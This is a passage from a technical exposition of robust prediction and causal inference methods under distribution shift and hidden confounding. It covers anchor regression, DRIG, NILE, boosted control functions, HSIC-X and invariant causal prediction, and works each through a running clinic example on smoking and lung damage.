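Jakobsen and Peters ran simulations with one covariate, 1 to 30 instruments and 50 to 150 observations, repeating each setting 15,000 times. PULSE often estimated the causal coefficient with a smaller mean squared error than two-stage least squares or the Fuller estimators when the instruments were weak and the correlation due to confounding was at most 0.2. Its estimates had more bias but varied much less. Ordinary least squares did even better in these settings because there was little confounding to correct, but PULSE did better than ordinary least squares when confounding was strong.

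With two covariates, PULSE's advantage depended more on the strength of the confounding. Among random systems with 50 observations each, PULSE had a smaller total squared error than a standard Fuller estimator in 87–92% of those with weak confounding, 20–28% of those with moderate confounding, and 13–16% of those with strong confounding.

These simulations measure errors in coefficients. To measure prediction errors, Jakobsen and Peters used data on 64 countries from Acemoglu and colleagues' study of how protection against expropriation affects income. The instrument is the death rate among early European settlers. They held out the countries with the highest and lowest death rates and predicted log income in those countries from a model fitted to the rest. The table gives mean squared errors for some of the 15 splits.

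| Countries held out | Ordinary | Two-stage | PULSE | Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.04 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Two-stage least squares predicted worse than ordinary least squares in 12 of the 15 splits. The Fuller estimator beat ordinary least squares in all nine splits with at least 16 countries held out. Of the 15 splits, PULSE beat ordinary least squares in seven, tied in six and lost in two. When the held-out countries were chosen at random instead, ordinary least squares was the most accurate method in 66% of 1,000 splits. This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is limited because the splits overlap and the data set is small.

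In two well-known data sets on education and wages, one with 329,509 men, PULSE returned the ordinary least squares estimate. Either confounding was weak or the test had too little power to detect it.

### Making an anchor by hand

Suitable instruments are rare, but analysts sometimes know of changes to the covariates that would leave the outcome unchanged. For example, rotating a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, apply such changes at random and treat the random amount, such as the angle of rotation, as similar to an instrument. This variable can't identify the causal effect because it carries no information about the outcome. They therefore minimise the instrumental-variable loss plus α times the ordinary loss. For linear predictors and squared error,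 this is the K-class estimator with κ = 1/(1 + α).

The clinic could do this with the cough score, since changing a recorded score doesn't change anyone's lungs. In the original example without dust, it would add a point to half of the scores at random, subtract a point from the rest, and use the added amount as the anchor. With κ = 0.8, the cough score gets a coefficient of 1/7, as if two training hospitals had used different questionnaires. This protects against a questionnaire that the training data never contained, but only because the clinic already knows that the cough score doesn't affect lung damage.

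Instruments can also help quantify a prediction's uncertainty. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) studies prediction intervals that guarantee a chosen coverage without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. It defines an *identification index* and proves that informative intervals are impossible when the index is below a threshold set by the desired coverage, but possible above it, even if the outcome is unbounded and the instrument doesn't identify its mean. In tests on wages and self-reported heights, coverage was generally near or above the target.

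## Can robustness extend to shifts that the training data barely show?

Anchor regression protects a predictor only against larger versions of the shifts in its training data, and it uses only shifts in averages. Suppose two hospitals have the same average cough score, but each nurse at the second hospital words the questions differently, which adds a random amount with mean 0 and variance 4 to every score there. The average prediction error is zero at both hospitals, so the anchor penalty is zero and anchor regression returns the least-squares coefficients for every γ. With equal numbers of patients, cough gets a coefficient of 1/4. If a new questionnaire later adds 4 points to every score, this predictor has a risk of 1.63, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

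### Learning from differences in spread

Shen and colleagues propose a method that does use such differences. They call it DRIG, short for Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients. It compares squared errors between environments instead of average errors. Let R_e(b) be the expected squared error in environment e, let R₀(b) be the smallest of these, and let the weights ω_e add up to 1. DRIG minimises

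R₀(b) + γ Σ_e ω_e (R_e(b) − R₀(b)).

With γ = 0, this is least squares in the least disturbed environment, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. Larger values penalise the extra error in the other environments more heavily.

If b is the coefficient of cough, the objective for the two hospitals is (1 − b)² + b² + 2γb², which is smallest at b = 1/(2 + 2γ). With γ = 8, the coefficient is 1/18, which is minimax for questionnaire shifts of up to 4 points. DRIG gives this coefficient even though the training hospitals had the same average score, because a random shift raises the squared error as much as a fixed shift of the same size.

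The proof of the general guarantee is short. A linear predictor's residual is a weighted sum of noise terms, so its risk in environment e is w·S_e w. Here w contains the weights, and S_e contains the average squares and products of the noise terms, including any shifts. The DRIG objective is therefore w·Mw, where

M = S₀ + γ Σ_e ω_e (S_e − S₀).

This is also the predictor's largest risk over all test distributions whose noise matrix is at most M in every direction. The shifts may affect the outcome and the hidden confounders as well as the covariates.

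The guarantee assumes a reference environment whose noise is no larger in any direction than that of the other environments. DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective if the other environments differ from the reference only by constant amounts added to the variables, and the weights match each environment's share of the data.

If the spreads differ too, DRIG protects against shifts in more directions. With only two hospitals, anchor regression can't recover the causal coefficients of both smoking and cough. DRIG's estimates approach those coefficients as γ grows if both variables are subject to additional, independent random disturbances in the second hospital.

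Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on the activity of ten genes in human cells, predicting one gene's activity from that of the other nine. They trained on 11,485 untreated cells and on ten smaller groups of cells in which experimenters had disturbed one of the ten genes. In the test cells, experimenters had disturbed other genes. DRIG's largest error fell as γ rose to about 5 and then levelled off, and it was generally lower than that of anchor regression. However, the researchers tested on the 50 groups, out of several hundred, where least squares fitted to untreated cells did worst, which favours robust methods.

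They also predicted heart rates in intensive care, training on 784 patients from four regions of the United States. DRIG improved on pooled least squares at a new hospital, while anchor regression did not. The test hospital contributed only 67 patients.

### When no environment is undisturbed

Sometimes no environment can serve as the reference. Suppose the variance of smoking is 3 higher than usual at one hospital, and the variance of the cough score is 3 higher than usual at the other. For large γ, minimizing the DRIG objective mainly equalizes the risks at the two hospitals, which a predictor with a cough coefficient of 1/6 can do. Because this predictor still uses the cough score, a new questionnaire can still increase its risk.

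The causal regularization of Berarducci and colleagues handles this case differently. The difference between the two hospitals' risks is

3(1 − b_X − b_Z)² − 3b_Z².

This expression has no minimum, but it is flat at exactly one point, b_X = 1 and b_Z = 0, which is the causal predictor. The method finds this point and builds a penalty that is zero there and positive elsewhere, by replacing any negative eigenvalues of the quadratic expression's matrix with their absolute values. It then minimises the average risk plus γ/2 times the penalty. The method's worst-case theorem uses the same penalty and needs no causal model.

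The limiting coefficients are causal only under three further conditions. The average outcome given its parents must be the same linear function in both environments, the causal predictor's error must have the same average product with each covariate in both, and the environments must differ enough to determine every coefficient. In one simulation where the second environment also shifted the outcome directly, the coefficients approached 0.44 for the cause and −0.92 for a child of the outcome, instead of the causal values of 1 and 0. Such coefficients are reasonable for prediction, because the child responds to a direct change in the outcome and the cause does not.

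Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, picking the value with the smallest penalty on held-out training data. This criterion measures how close the estimate is to the flat point, so it mainly reflects how precisely that point can be estimated from the data. It provides no information about how large future shifts will be. In two simulations, the selected value was the largest candidate.

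They used the same gene data as Shen and colleagues but tested on all 417 groups of cells not used for training. With the full training sample, least squares had lower error than causal regularization in 75% of the groups. With only 100 cells from each training environment, causal regularization had lower error in 77%. Most differences were small, but causal regularization avoided some of the largest errors.

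### Shifts that few patients experienced

Anchor regression penalises an average over all patients, so it needs a large γ to cover large shifts that are rare in the training data. A large γ reduces accuracy in the common environments.

Londschien's variant replaces this average with the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of the data. CVaR anchor regression minimises

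average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (anchor part)² over the worst fraction α.

With α = 1, this is ordinary anchor regression. Londschien gives an example with common shifts of size 1 in one covariate and rare shifts of size 3 in another. Neither covariate affects the outcome, but each shares a hidden confounder with it. The equations give the following coefficients and risks.

| Method | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Risk under common shifts | Risk under rare shifts |
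|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The CVaR version predicts better than anchor regression in both kinds of environment, because it mainly reduces the coefficient of the covariate with the large shifts. Minimising the larger of the two risks would hardly change the least-squares predictor. The outcome is noisier in the common environments, so the two risks are already almost equal.

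As with anchor regression, the objective equals a worst-case risk over a set of shifts. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the set contains all weighted averages of the training shifts and their opposites, scaled by √γ. With γ = 1, it therefore includes every training shift, however rare. If the shifts are normally distributed, the CVaR version has no advantage, because it gives the same predictor as anchor regression with a larger γ and its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

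Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, training on about six million trips from July 2019 and predicting fares in April 2020, during the pandemic. The anchor was the pickup zone. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while barely changing the average error overall. This held for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, although the theorem covers only linear models.

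### Directions in which the data never moved

The methods so far need at least some movement in a direction to protect against shifts in it. Suppose the clinic records smoking X and a blood marker M, and the true system is

Y = X + H + ε,  M = H + V,

where H is a hidden cause and all noise terms have variance 1. The training regions differ only in cigarette prices. Least squares and anchor regression both give X + M/2, for every γ, with a risk of 1.5.

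A new drug will shift the marker. In the true system the drug doesn't affect lung damage, so the clinic should ignore the marker if the shift is large. But the training data are equally consistent with a system in which the marker damages the lungs with a coefficient of 1/2 and there is no confounder. In that system, X + M/2 stays accurate however far the drug moves the marker.

Kostin and colleagues study this problem, in which the training data only *partially identify* the risk. They define a predictor's *worst-case robust risk* as its largest risk over all models that fit the training data and all allowed test shifts. This risk can be infinite if the causal coefficients are unbounded, so they assume a bound on the coefficients' overall size.

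Suppose the clinic is confident that the marker's causal coefficient is between −1 and 1, and that the drug shifts the marker by at most t. A predictor with coefficient 1 on smoking and b on the marker then has a worst-case robust risk of

1.5 + 2(b − 1/2)² + t²(1 + |b|)².

The best b is 1/2 at t = 0, 1/3 at t = 0.5, and 0 for t ≥ 1. At t = 2, the predictor without the marker has a worst-case robust risk of 6, compared with 10.5 for least squares and anchor regression.

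Let C be the largest possible size of the part of the causal coefficients that the training data can't determine. Kostin and colleagues prove that every predictor's worst-case robust risk is at least C²t² plus the smallest worst-case risk achievable under the familiar shifts. Once t is large enough, the best predictor gives no weight to the new directions. The worst-case robust risk of anchor regression and least squares grows faster, as (C + c)²t², where c is the size of their coefficients in the new directions. But anchor regression is nearly optimal when the new shifts are very small.

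Their estimator minimises the sum of the squared error in a reference environment, a penalty for departing from the causal coefficients in the familiar directions, and a penalty for using the new directions. For large shifts, its worst-case risk approaches the best possible value as the sample grows.

The advice to ignore the marker depends on the bound. For a predictor that uses the marker, the worst case is a causal coefficient of −1, meaning that raising the marker would protect the lungs. If the clinic could rule out negative effects, leaving a coefficient between 0 and 1, the best b would be 1/2 for every t, so knowing the sign of an effect can matter more than knowing the size of the shift.

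Kostin and colleagues tested the new estimator on 28 gene-prediction problems, each with three genes as covariates. The training data contained untreated cells and cells in which experimenters had disturbed one covariate. When the test cells had the same disturbance, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When some test cells had a different covariate disturbed, both did worse than least squares, and the new estimator did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the share of unfamiliar disturbances.

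### Making environments from a single data set

Yang and colleagues' method needs no observed environments. It creates synthetic ones by giving some patients more weight according to their predictions, with each set of weights acting as one environment. The method relies on the causal predictor having the same expected squared error at every predicted value, which holds when the noise is additive and independent of the prediction. The weighting therefore leaves the causal predictor's average squared error unchanged.

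Least squares may not have this property. In the clinic, suppose ε and V are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and smoking is normally distributed. When ε and V are equal, (X + Z)/2 predicts damage exactly, and otherwise it is off by 1. Its expected squared error is 0.62 for patients with a prediction of 0 but 0.14 for those with a prediction of 3. The causal predictor's squared error is 1 for every patient.

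To measure such differences, the method compares the average squared error among patients whose predictions fall below a threshold with the overall average. It repeats this for every threshold and combines the squared differences, weighted by the share of patients below each threshold, into a penalty. The objective is the mean squared error plus λ times this penalty. Yang and colleagues prove that this objective equals a worst-case risk over reweightings of the patients, minus a term that increases with the size of the reweighting. This guarantee doesn't cover changes in the distribution of the outcome given the covariates, such as those a new questionnaire would cause.

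The method can protect against a new questionnaire only by recovering the causal predictor. As λ grows, it approaches that predictor if no predictor with constant squared error is correlated with the outcome's noise. This condition fails if all the variables are normally distributed and least squares differs from the causal predictor. The least-squares error is then independent of the covariates, so its penalty is zero and the method returns the least-squares predictor, (X + Z)/2, for every λ.

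Their linear simulation, in which least squares failed when the child's mechanism changed, used non-normal noise for this reason. With a very large λ, the method nearly recovered the causal coefficients from a single environment, and its error stayed close to that of the causal predictor after every change. In a nonlinear simulation, a neural network only partly recovered the causal function. When the child's coefficient changed sign, the error was 3.06 without the penalty and 1.95 with λ = 500, compared with about 1 for the causal function. Much larger values of λ moved the fit further from the causal function again.

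The method can also help when environments exist but barely differ. If two questionnaires move the cough score by only 0.1 points in either direction, anchor regression with γ = 16 still gives cough a coefficient of 0.46, and it takes γ = 1,600 to lower that coefficient to 1/18. Yang and colleagues simulate a similar case, where an anchor disturbs a child of the outcome so weakly that anchor regression and DRIG keep relying on that child. The synthetic penalty doesn't depend on the anchor's strength. Yang and colleagues also add the penalty to the DRIG objective, and the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most of their tests on gene data.

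### What the analyst has to know

| Method | Training data | Choices and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| DRIG | Several environments, one of them least disturbed | How much larger future shifts may be (γ) |
| Causal regularization | Two environments that differ | γ |
| CVaR anchor regression | An anchor, usually many environments | γ and the fraction α |
| Worst-case robust predictor | A reference environment and others | Directions and sizes of new shifts, and a bound on the causal coefficients |
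| Synthetic environments | One data set | λ, additive independent noise, and no misleading alternative with constant error |

Covariate data from the new setting can replace some of these choices. Shen and colleagues extend DRIG to choose γ and the environment weights so that the average squares and products of the covariates match those in the new setting. A few outcomes from that setting can improve the match.

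García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, build on Generative Invariance, a method with no γ to choose. It regresses the outcome on the covariates and on their deviations from the average in each environment. The coefficients on the covariates are causal, and those on the deviations capture the information in the deviations about the hidden confounder. The method requires the environments' average covariates to span every direction. When they barely do, the Bayesian version relies more on its prior.

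In the smoking example with dust as a hidden confounder, the method predicts 2X − m, where m is average smoking in the new region. If only cigarette prices change, this equals the earlier predictor 2X − A, which has a constant risk of 3, but the clinic doesn't have to look up the prices. If average dust exposure rises by s instead, the risk becomes 3 + 4s², because the method treats the whole rise in average smoking as unrelated to dust.

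## What can be guaranteed when the relations are nonlinear?

Most guarantees for anchor regression and related methods assume linear equations. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so its slope between two levels of smoking also holds at every other level. If lung damage rises with smoking along a curve, different curves can agree for every training patient and diverge beyond the heaviest smoker in the training data. If there is also a hidden confounder, an anchor that is enough to identify the slope of a line may not be enough to identify the shape of a curve, even within the training range.

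To see the problem inside the range, take the smoking example again, with dust H as the hidden confounder and two regions, A = 1 and A = −1, that differ in cigarette prices:

X = A + H + ε_X,  Y = X + 2H + ε_Y.

Suppose the clinic doesn't know that the relation is a straight line and also considers predictors of the form X + c(X² − 3). X² averages 3 in both regions, so the average error is zero in both, whatever c is. Two regional averages can determine an intercept and a slope but not a third coefficient. But in a region where prices push smoking up by 3, X² averages 11, so the predictions are off by 8c on average.

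### Outside the training range

Christiansen and colleagues give conditions for finding a minimax predictor when the causal function may be nonlinear. Knowing the function on the covariates' training range is enough if the interventions keep the covariates within that range and either all of the interventions preserve the confounding or at least one removes it.

If interventions push the covariates outside the training range, a guarantee requires the extra assumption that the function's values on that range determine it everywhere. This holds for weighted sums of a fixed list of functions, such as polynomials of a known degree, if the training data are sufficient to distinguish the functions. It also holds for smooth functions that continue as straight lines beyond the range. The test data may then lie arbitrarily far from the training data.

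Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the causal function can be any continuous function, every predictor can have arbitrarily large errors outside the training range. This is because, for any predictor the clinic chooses, some continuous function matches the causal function on the training range but differs from the predictor by as much as one likes outside it.

A limit on the slope gives a partial guarantee. Suppose the clinic knows that one more cigarette a day changes the damage score by at most 0.5 points in either direction. Its training patients smoke up to 20 a day, but patients at a new hospital smoke up to 30. Two curves that agree at 20 can differ by 10 points at 30, so the clinic's worst-case risk can exceed the best possible by as much as 100. In general, if the slope is at most L and the test data reach a distance δ beyond the training range, the excess is at most 4δ²L²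 when every intervention removes the confounding. When only some do, the bound has an extra term, 4δL times the standard deviation of the hidden part ξ. Both bounds grow with δ, so they are useful only close to the training data.

When the shift comes from the anchor, the clinic also has to know how the anchor affects the covariates. Suppose it knows that damage depends linearly on smoking, but it has seen only two price levels and doesn't know how smoking responds to others. A new price level could raise smoking by 3 units or by 300. The same difficulty arises when the anchor is a list of hospitals and the test data come from one that isn't on it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that in such cases, under hidden confounding, any predictor other than the causal one can have an arbitrarily large error. The causal predictor's error stays constant, but it need not be close to minimax. They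 conclude that anchor regression extends to nonlinear systems only under strong assumptions.

An analyst can sometimes widen the training range instead. Christiansen and colleagues interpret data augmentation as doing this, because rotating or recolouring training images adds covariate values that the original data lacked.

### Extending the curve as a straight line

Christiansen and colleagues propose NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator) for a single covariate and a single instrument. The method assumes that the causal function is a smooth curve between the smallest and largest training values of the covariate and continues beyond them as a straight line with the slope it has at the edge.

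The curve is a weighted sum of k spline functions, which are pieces of cubic polynomials joined smoothly. Identifying k weights requires at least k instruments, so the method makes them by applying a second set of spline functions to the original instrument. It then minimises

squared error + λ × (squared part of the error that the instruments predict) + γ × (curvature of the fit).

Cross-validation provides an initial γ. As in PULSE, λ is the smallest value at which the errors pass a test for being unrelated to the instruments. The method multiplies γ by 1 + λ so the curve stays equally smooth. If the causal function has the assumed form, some intervention removes the confounding, and the instrument varies in enough ways, the worst-case risk approaches the best possible value as the sample grows. The clinic's two regions don't vary in enough ways, because any function of a two-valued variable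 has at most two values.

In simulations with 200 observations, Christiansen and colleagues compared NILE with an existing nonparametric instrumental-variable method and with ordinary regression extended in a straight line. The existing method was slightly better inside the training range, but NILE was better under strong interventions. Without confounding, the average selected λ was 0.015 and NILE behaved like ordinary regression. The average rose to 2.4 and then 5.1 as confounding got stronger. When the instrument had no influence on the covariate, NILE again matched ordinary regression, which avoids wild estimates but leaves the confounding bias in place. The true functions in these simulations were linear outside the training range, as NILE assumes, so the results don't show how it performs when that assumption is wrong.

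### Control functions

Two regions can reveal more about a curve if the analyst uses individual patients rather than regional averages. A *control function* does this in two steps. The clinic first regresses smoking on the region and keeps the remainder, V = X − A, which here equals H + ε_X. It then regresses lung damage on both smoking and V. If the anchor is independent of V and the hidden part ξ = 2H + ε_Y, then

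E[Y | X, V] = f(X) + E[ξ | V],

where f is the causal function. Once V is known, smoking adds information only about the region, which is unrelated to dust. With normal noise, E[ξ | V] = V, so the regression gives X + V.

This reveals curvature because the clinic can compare patients with the same V across the two regions. They have the same average dust exposure, but one group smokes V + 1 and the other V − 1. The difference in their average damage is f(V + 1) − f(V − 1), which is 2 at every V if f(X) = X. If f also contained cX², the difference would be 2 + 4cV, which changes with V. The clinic can therefore rule out the quadratic term, which it could not do from the regional averages. It still can't rule out a wave that repeats every 2 units, since the wave adds the same amount at V + 1 and V − 1. To rule that out, the clinic needs more price levels or an assumption that f is simple.

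At prediction time, a clinic that knows the local price level can calculate V and predict f(X) + V, with a risk of 3. A clinic that doesn't know the price level could use f(X) alone, with a risk of 5, or guess V from smoking. Guessing V from smoking amounts to ordinary regression, which relies on a relation between smoking and V that changes whenever prices do.

### Boosted control functions

Other covariates may allow a safer guess. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted Control Functions*, look for the part of the covariates that the anchor cannot move and use it to predict the confounded part of the outcome. Their model is

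X = KA + V,  Y = f(X) + ξ,

where X now contains all the covariates, the matrix K contains the effects of the anchor on them, and A is independent of V and ξ. The two noise terms V and ξ may depend on each other, so hidden confounding is allowed. Training and test data differ only in the distribution of A.

Let R be a matrix that selects every combination of covariates that the anchor leaves alone, so that RK = 0 and RX = RV. The *boosted control function* is

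f*(x) = f(x) + E[ξ | RX = Rx].

Suppose the clinic also measures a blood marker of dust exposure, M = H + V_M, where V_M has variance 1. Prices affect smoking but not the marker, so RX is M. The best prediction of ξ from M is M itself, and the boosted control function is X + M.

| Predictor | Training risk | Risk at price level t |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, X | 5 | 5 |
| Least squares, 1.4X + 0.8M | 2.6 | 2.44 + 0.16t² |
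| Boosted control function, X + M | 3 | 3 |

Least squares does worse than the boosted control function once t exceeds 1.9, and worse than the causal predictor once t exceeds 4. If cheap cigarettes also raised the marker by half a unit, prices would move both covariates but not the combination M − X/2. The clinic could use that combination instead, because it still rises with dust exposure.

The prediction error, ξ − E[ξ | RX], does not involve the anchor A, so its distribution is the same whatever values A takes. *Boosted Control Functions* requires this strong form of invariance. A weaker form, such as equal average errors in the training regions, would also allow the predictor X + c(X² − 3), which goes wrong as soon as prices leave the levels seen in training.

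The marker also shows why the boosted control function can be identifiable when the causal function isn't. Prices never move the marker, so the clinic can't tell whether the marker damages the lungs or only indicates dust. M belongs to f if the marker damages the lungs with a coefficient of 1, and to E[ξ | RX] if it only indicates dust, but the sum is X + M in both cases. More generally, when the anchor varies continuously and the functions are smooth, the training data determine f up to a function of RX, and any such function cancels out of f*.

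Gnecco and colleagues prove that the boosted control function is worst-case optimal under distribution shifts. In the clinic example, this holds only if price differences can become large. As prices vary more widely, smoking becomes less informative about a patient's dust exposure, until only the marker is informative and no predictor can have a risk below 3. If prices stay close to their training levels, least squares has the lower worst-case risk. Invariance adds 0.4 to the training error here, which equals the mean squared difference between the two predictors. The optimality result also doesn't remove the extrapolation problem, because the clinic still has to know f at the levels of smoking that occur in the new region.

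To estimate f*, Gnecco and colleagues propose an algorithm called ControlTwicing, which works with flexible machine-learning regressions. (Twicing is an old statistical term for fitting the residuals of a first fit and adding the result to it.) The estimation has three parts:

1. Regress the covariates on the anchor, keep the remainders V, and find the combinations of covariates that the anchor doesn't move.
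2. Fit the outcome as a function of the covariates plus a function of V.
3. Subtract the fitted function of the covariates from the outcome, regress what is left on the unmoved combinations, and add this prediction back.

They compare the method with robust and ordinary regression on synthetic and real data. On California house prices, the boosted control function and its competitor both used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. This comparison is demanding because boosting copes with shifts in hidden confounders in tabular data better than many methods designed for changing distributions, as Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*.

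### When the anchor affects the outcome directly

The model also covers some anchors that affect the outcome directly. In the earlier example, the region with cheap cigarettes also has worse hospitals, which add 0.5A to lung damage. Since A = X − V, this extra damage equals 0.5X − 0.5V. The clinic can therefore rewrite the outcome's equation as

Y = 1.5X + (ξ − 0.5V),

and the new noise term is still independent of the anchor. The function 1.5X is no longer causal, but its errors keep their distribution as long as hospital quality and prices change together. Anchor regression approached the same coefficient for large γ.

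This works if the direct effect is linear in the anchor and involves only those combinations of anchor variables that also affect the covariates. If hospital quality were a separate anchor with no effect on smoking or the marker, the covariates would carry no information about it, and the errors would change with it. A direct effect proportional to A² would not work either, because (X − V)² contains a product of X and V and so cannot be written as a function of X plus noise.

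### Errors that are independent of the instrument

An instrument usually provides more information than standard methods use. Two-stage least squares requires only that the errors be uncorrelated with the instrument. Researchers usually justify this by arguing that the instrument affects the outcome only through the covariates and has no common cause with it. That argument also implies a stronger condition, that the errors are independent of the instrument. *Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) imposes independence instead.

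The predictor X + c(X² − 3) has the same average error in both regions, but the variance of its error can differ. With normal noise, the variance is 5 + 16c² − 8c where cigarettes are cheap and 5 + 16c² + 8c where they are expensive. At c = 0.1, the variances are 4.36 and 5.96. The errors are independent of the region only when c = 0, so two regions are enough to rule out the quadratic term. This result depends on the confounding. If dust affected only the lungs, the errors would have the same distribution in both regions for every c, and the independence condition could not determine the curve.

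Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example in which the instrument never moves the average of the covariate at all:

X = AH + ε_X,  Y = X + H + ε_Y,

where A is normal with mean zero. Here the instrument changes the direction and strength of the confounder's effect. For every coefficient b, the error is uncorrelated with A, so two-stage least squares has nothing to work with. But the variance of the error at a given A is

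(1 + (1 − b)A)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

which is constant only if b = 1. With b = 2, it is 2 at A = 1 and 6 at A = −1. A control function would fail in this system. The average of X is zero at every A, so V equals X and the regression can't separate f(X) from the confounded part.

Their method, HSIC-X, searches for the function whose errors depend least on the instrument. It measures dependence with the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, which is high when patients with similar values of the instrument also tend to have similar errors. With a suitable measure of similarity, the criterion is zero exactly when the instrument and the errors are independent. The search uses gradient descent, so the function can be a neural network. Because the search can stop at a poor solution, the method starts from the least-squares fit and tests the resulting errors for independence from the instrument. If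 the test rejects independence, the method restarts from random values. Independence doesn't determine the intercept, so the method sets the average error to zero at the end.

A variant, HSIC-X-pen, adds λ times the prediction error to the criterion and uses the largest λ at which the errors still pass the independence test. The added term matters when many functions give independent errors. In the blood marker example, every predictor of the form X + h(M) gives independent errors, and the most accurate is X + M, the boosted control function.

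### What independence guarantees for prediction

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if a predictor's errors are independent of the instrument, its expected loss stays the same under any new distribution of the instrument that contains only values from the training data. The errors have the same distribution at each value, so changing how often each value occurs doesn't change the expected loss. The result holds for any convex loss and doesn't require the analyst to identify the causal function. For the clinic, it covers only new mixtures of the two regions, not a third price level.

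The most accurate such predictor is also minimax if the covariates keep their training range and some allowed distribution of the instrument removes the confounding, given the other covariates, between the outcome and the covariates that the instrument moves. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that when the instrument acts additively, removing this confounding is generally possible only if there was none to begin with. The clinic's example does not meet these conditions. If the clinic predicts from smoking alone, least squares has a risk of 3.67 in every mixture of the two regions, while the predictor with independent errors has a risk of 5.

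One of their simulations met the condition by design. The instrument ranged from 0 to 4, and a hidden cause stopped affecting the first covariate when the instrument exceeded 3.5. Another hidden cause affected a second covariate, which the instrument did not affect. They trained on 3,000 observations with mostly low values of the instrument and tested on increasingly high ones. HSIC-X-pen and the true causal function were much more stable than least squares and anchor regression. The causal function was the most stable but predicted poorly under small shifts, because it did not use the helpful information in the second covariate. HSIC-X-pen beat anchor regression in most cases, because the instrument mainly changed the spread of the first covariate and anchor regression responds only to changes in averages.

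In simulations of causal estimation with 1,000 observations, two-stage least squares did worse than ordinary least squares when the instrument affected only the variance of the covariate, and also, at every instrument strength, when the causal function was curved and the instrument had two values. HSIC-X did substantially better than ordinary least squares in both situations. With neural networks, it also did better than DeepIV (Hartford and colleagues' method) and another method that relies on average errors.

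Saengkyongam and colleagues then returned to the education and wage data from 3,010 American men, using whether they grew up near a four-year college as the instrument. The table shows the estimated effect of a year of education on log wages.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
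| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

The HSIC-X interval is half as wide as that of two-stage least squares and excludes the ordinary estimate. It is narrower because HSIC-X makes a stronger assumption, which would be false if wages varied more among men who grew up near a college for reasons unrelated to education. The interval could then be misleadingly narrow.

### How the three methods fail

| Method | What the anchor must do | What else must hold |
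|---|---|---|
| NILE | Shift the average of the covariate in many different ways | The causal function continues as a straight line outside the training range |
| Boosted control function | Add a linear term to the covariates and be independent of the remainders | Future shifts move only the combinations that the anchor moves, and the data determine f at the test points |
| HSIC-X-pen | Be independent of the outcome's hidden part | The test data contain only anchor values seen in training |

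NILE's riskiest assumption is about data the clinic has never seen. If damage rises by one point per unit of smoking at the edge of the training range and then levels off, the prediction for a patient δ units beyond the edge is too high by δ points. No test on the training data can detect this error.

The boosted control function is vulnerable to changes in the covariates it treats as undisturbed. If recalibrating a blood test adds t to every marker value, the risk of X + M rises to 3 + t², which exceeds the causal predictor's risk once t is above 1.4.

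The method also fails if the anchor changes the spread of the covariates, for example when a tax affects heavy smokers more than light ones. The remainders V then depend on the anchor, and the regression on X and V no longer isolates the causal function.

HSIC-X is more sensitive to differences in noise than the other two methods. Suppose the true relation is the straight line X, but hospitals in the region with cheap cigarettes measure lung damage less precisely, which adds 0.8 to the noise variance there. The errors of the correct predictor then depend on the region. Adding 0.05X² to the predictor would make the error variances in the two regions equal, so a method that looks for independent errors can choose a curve even though the true relation is straight. The extra noise doesn't change the regional averages, so a method that uses only those averages and assumes a straight line would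 still find the right slope.

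## Can tests of invariance find a safe set of predictors when variables are hidden or the model is wrong?

The methods so far take the covariates as given and adjust the coefficients or the curve. An analyst can also use the differences between environments to choose the covariates, because the true parents form an invariant set when no variables are hidden and the outcome's equation stays the same.

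### Testing every subset

*Invariant causal prediction*, the method of Peters and colleagues, turns this into a search with three steps.

1. For each subset of the covariates, including the empty one, regress the outcome on that subset. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the covariates that belong to every subset that passed.

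A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data, then compares the average and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the others.

Suppose the true parents are an invariant set, and the test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time. Then, with probability at least 95%, every covariate the method returns is a parent. This is because the method returns the intersection of all the sets that pass, so if the set of true parents passes, the intersection can't contain anything outside it. The number of subsets tested doesn't matter, because the argument depends only on the test of the true parents.

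The guarantee covers only false inclusions, so the method can still miss parents. With a single environment, for example, the empty set passes the invariance test, so the method returns no predictors. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear systems with normal noise, the method can recover all the parents if every covariate is the sole target of an intervention in some environment. A single intervention is enough if it targets only a parent that all the other parents directly affect, barring coincidences among the coefficients. Intervening on an effect of the outcome only rules out that effect and its descendants.

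In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, the method kept its rate of false selections at or below 5%, while every competing method had a rate of 40% or more in some systems. But it was the method that most often found exactly the right set in only 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-normal noise.

### A remote cause in place of a parent

Hidden confounders break the assumption that the true parents are invariant. Take the smoking example with unrecorded dust exposure H, and suppose the clinic also records how cheaply each patient can buy cigarettes, C. This score averages 1 in one region and −1 in the other, and it varies within regions with variance 1. The equations are

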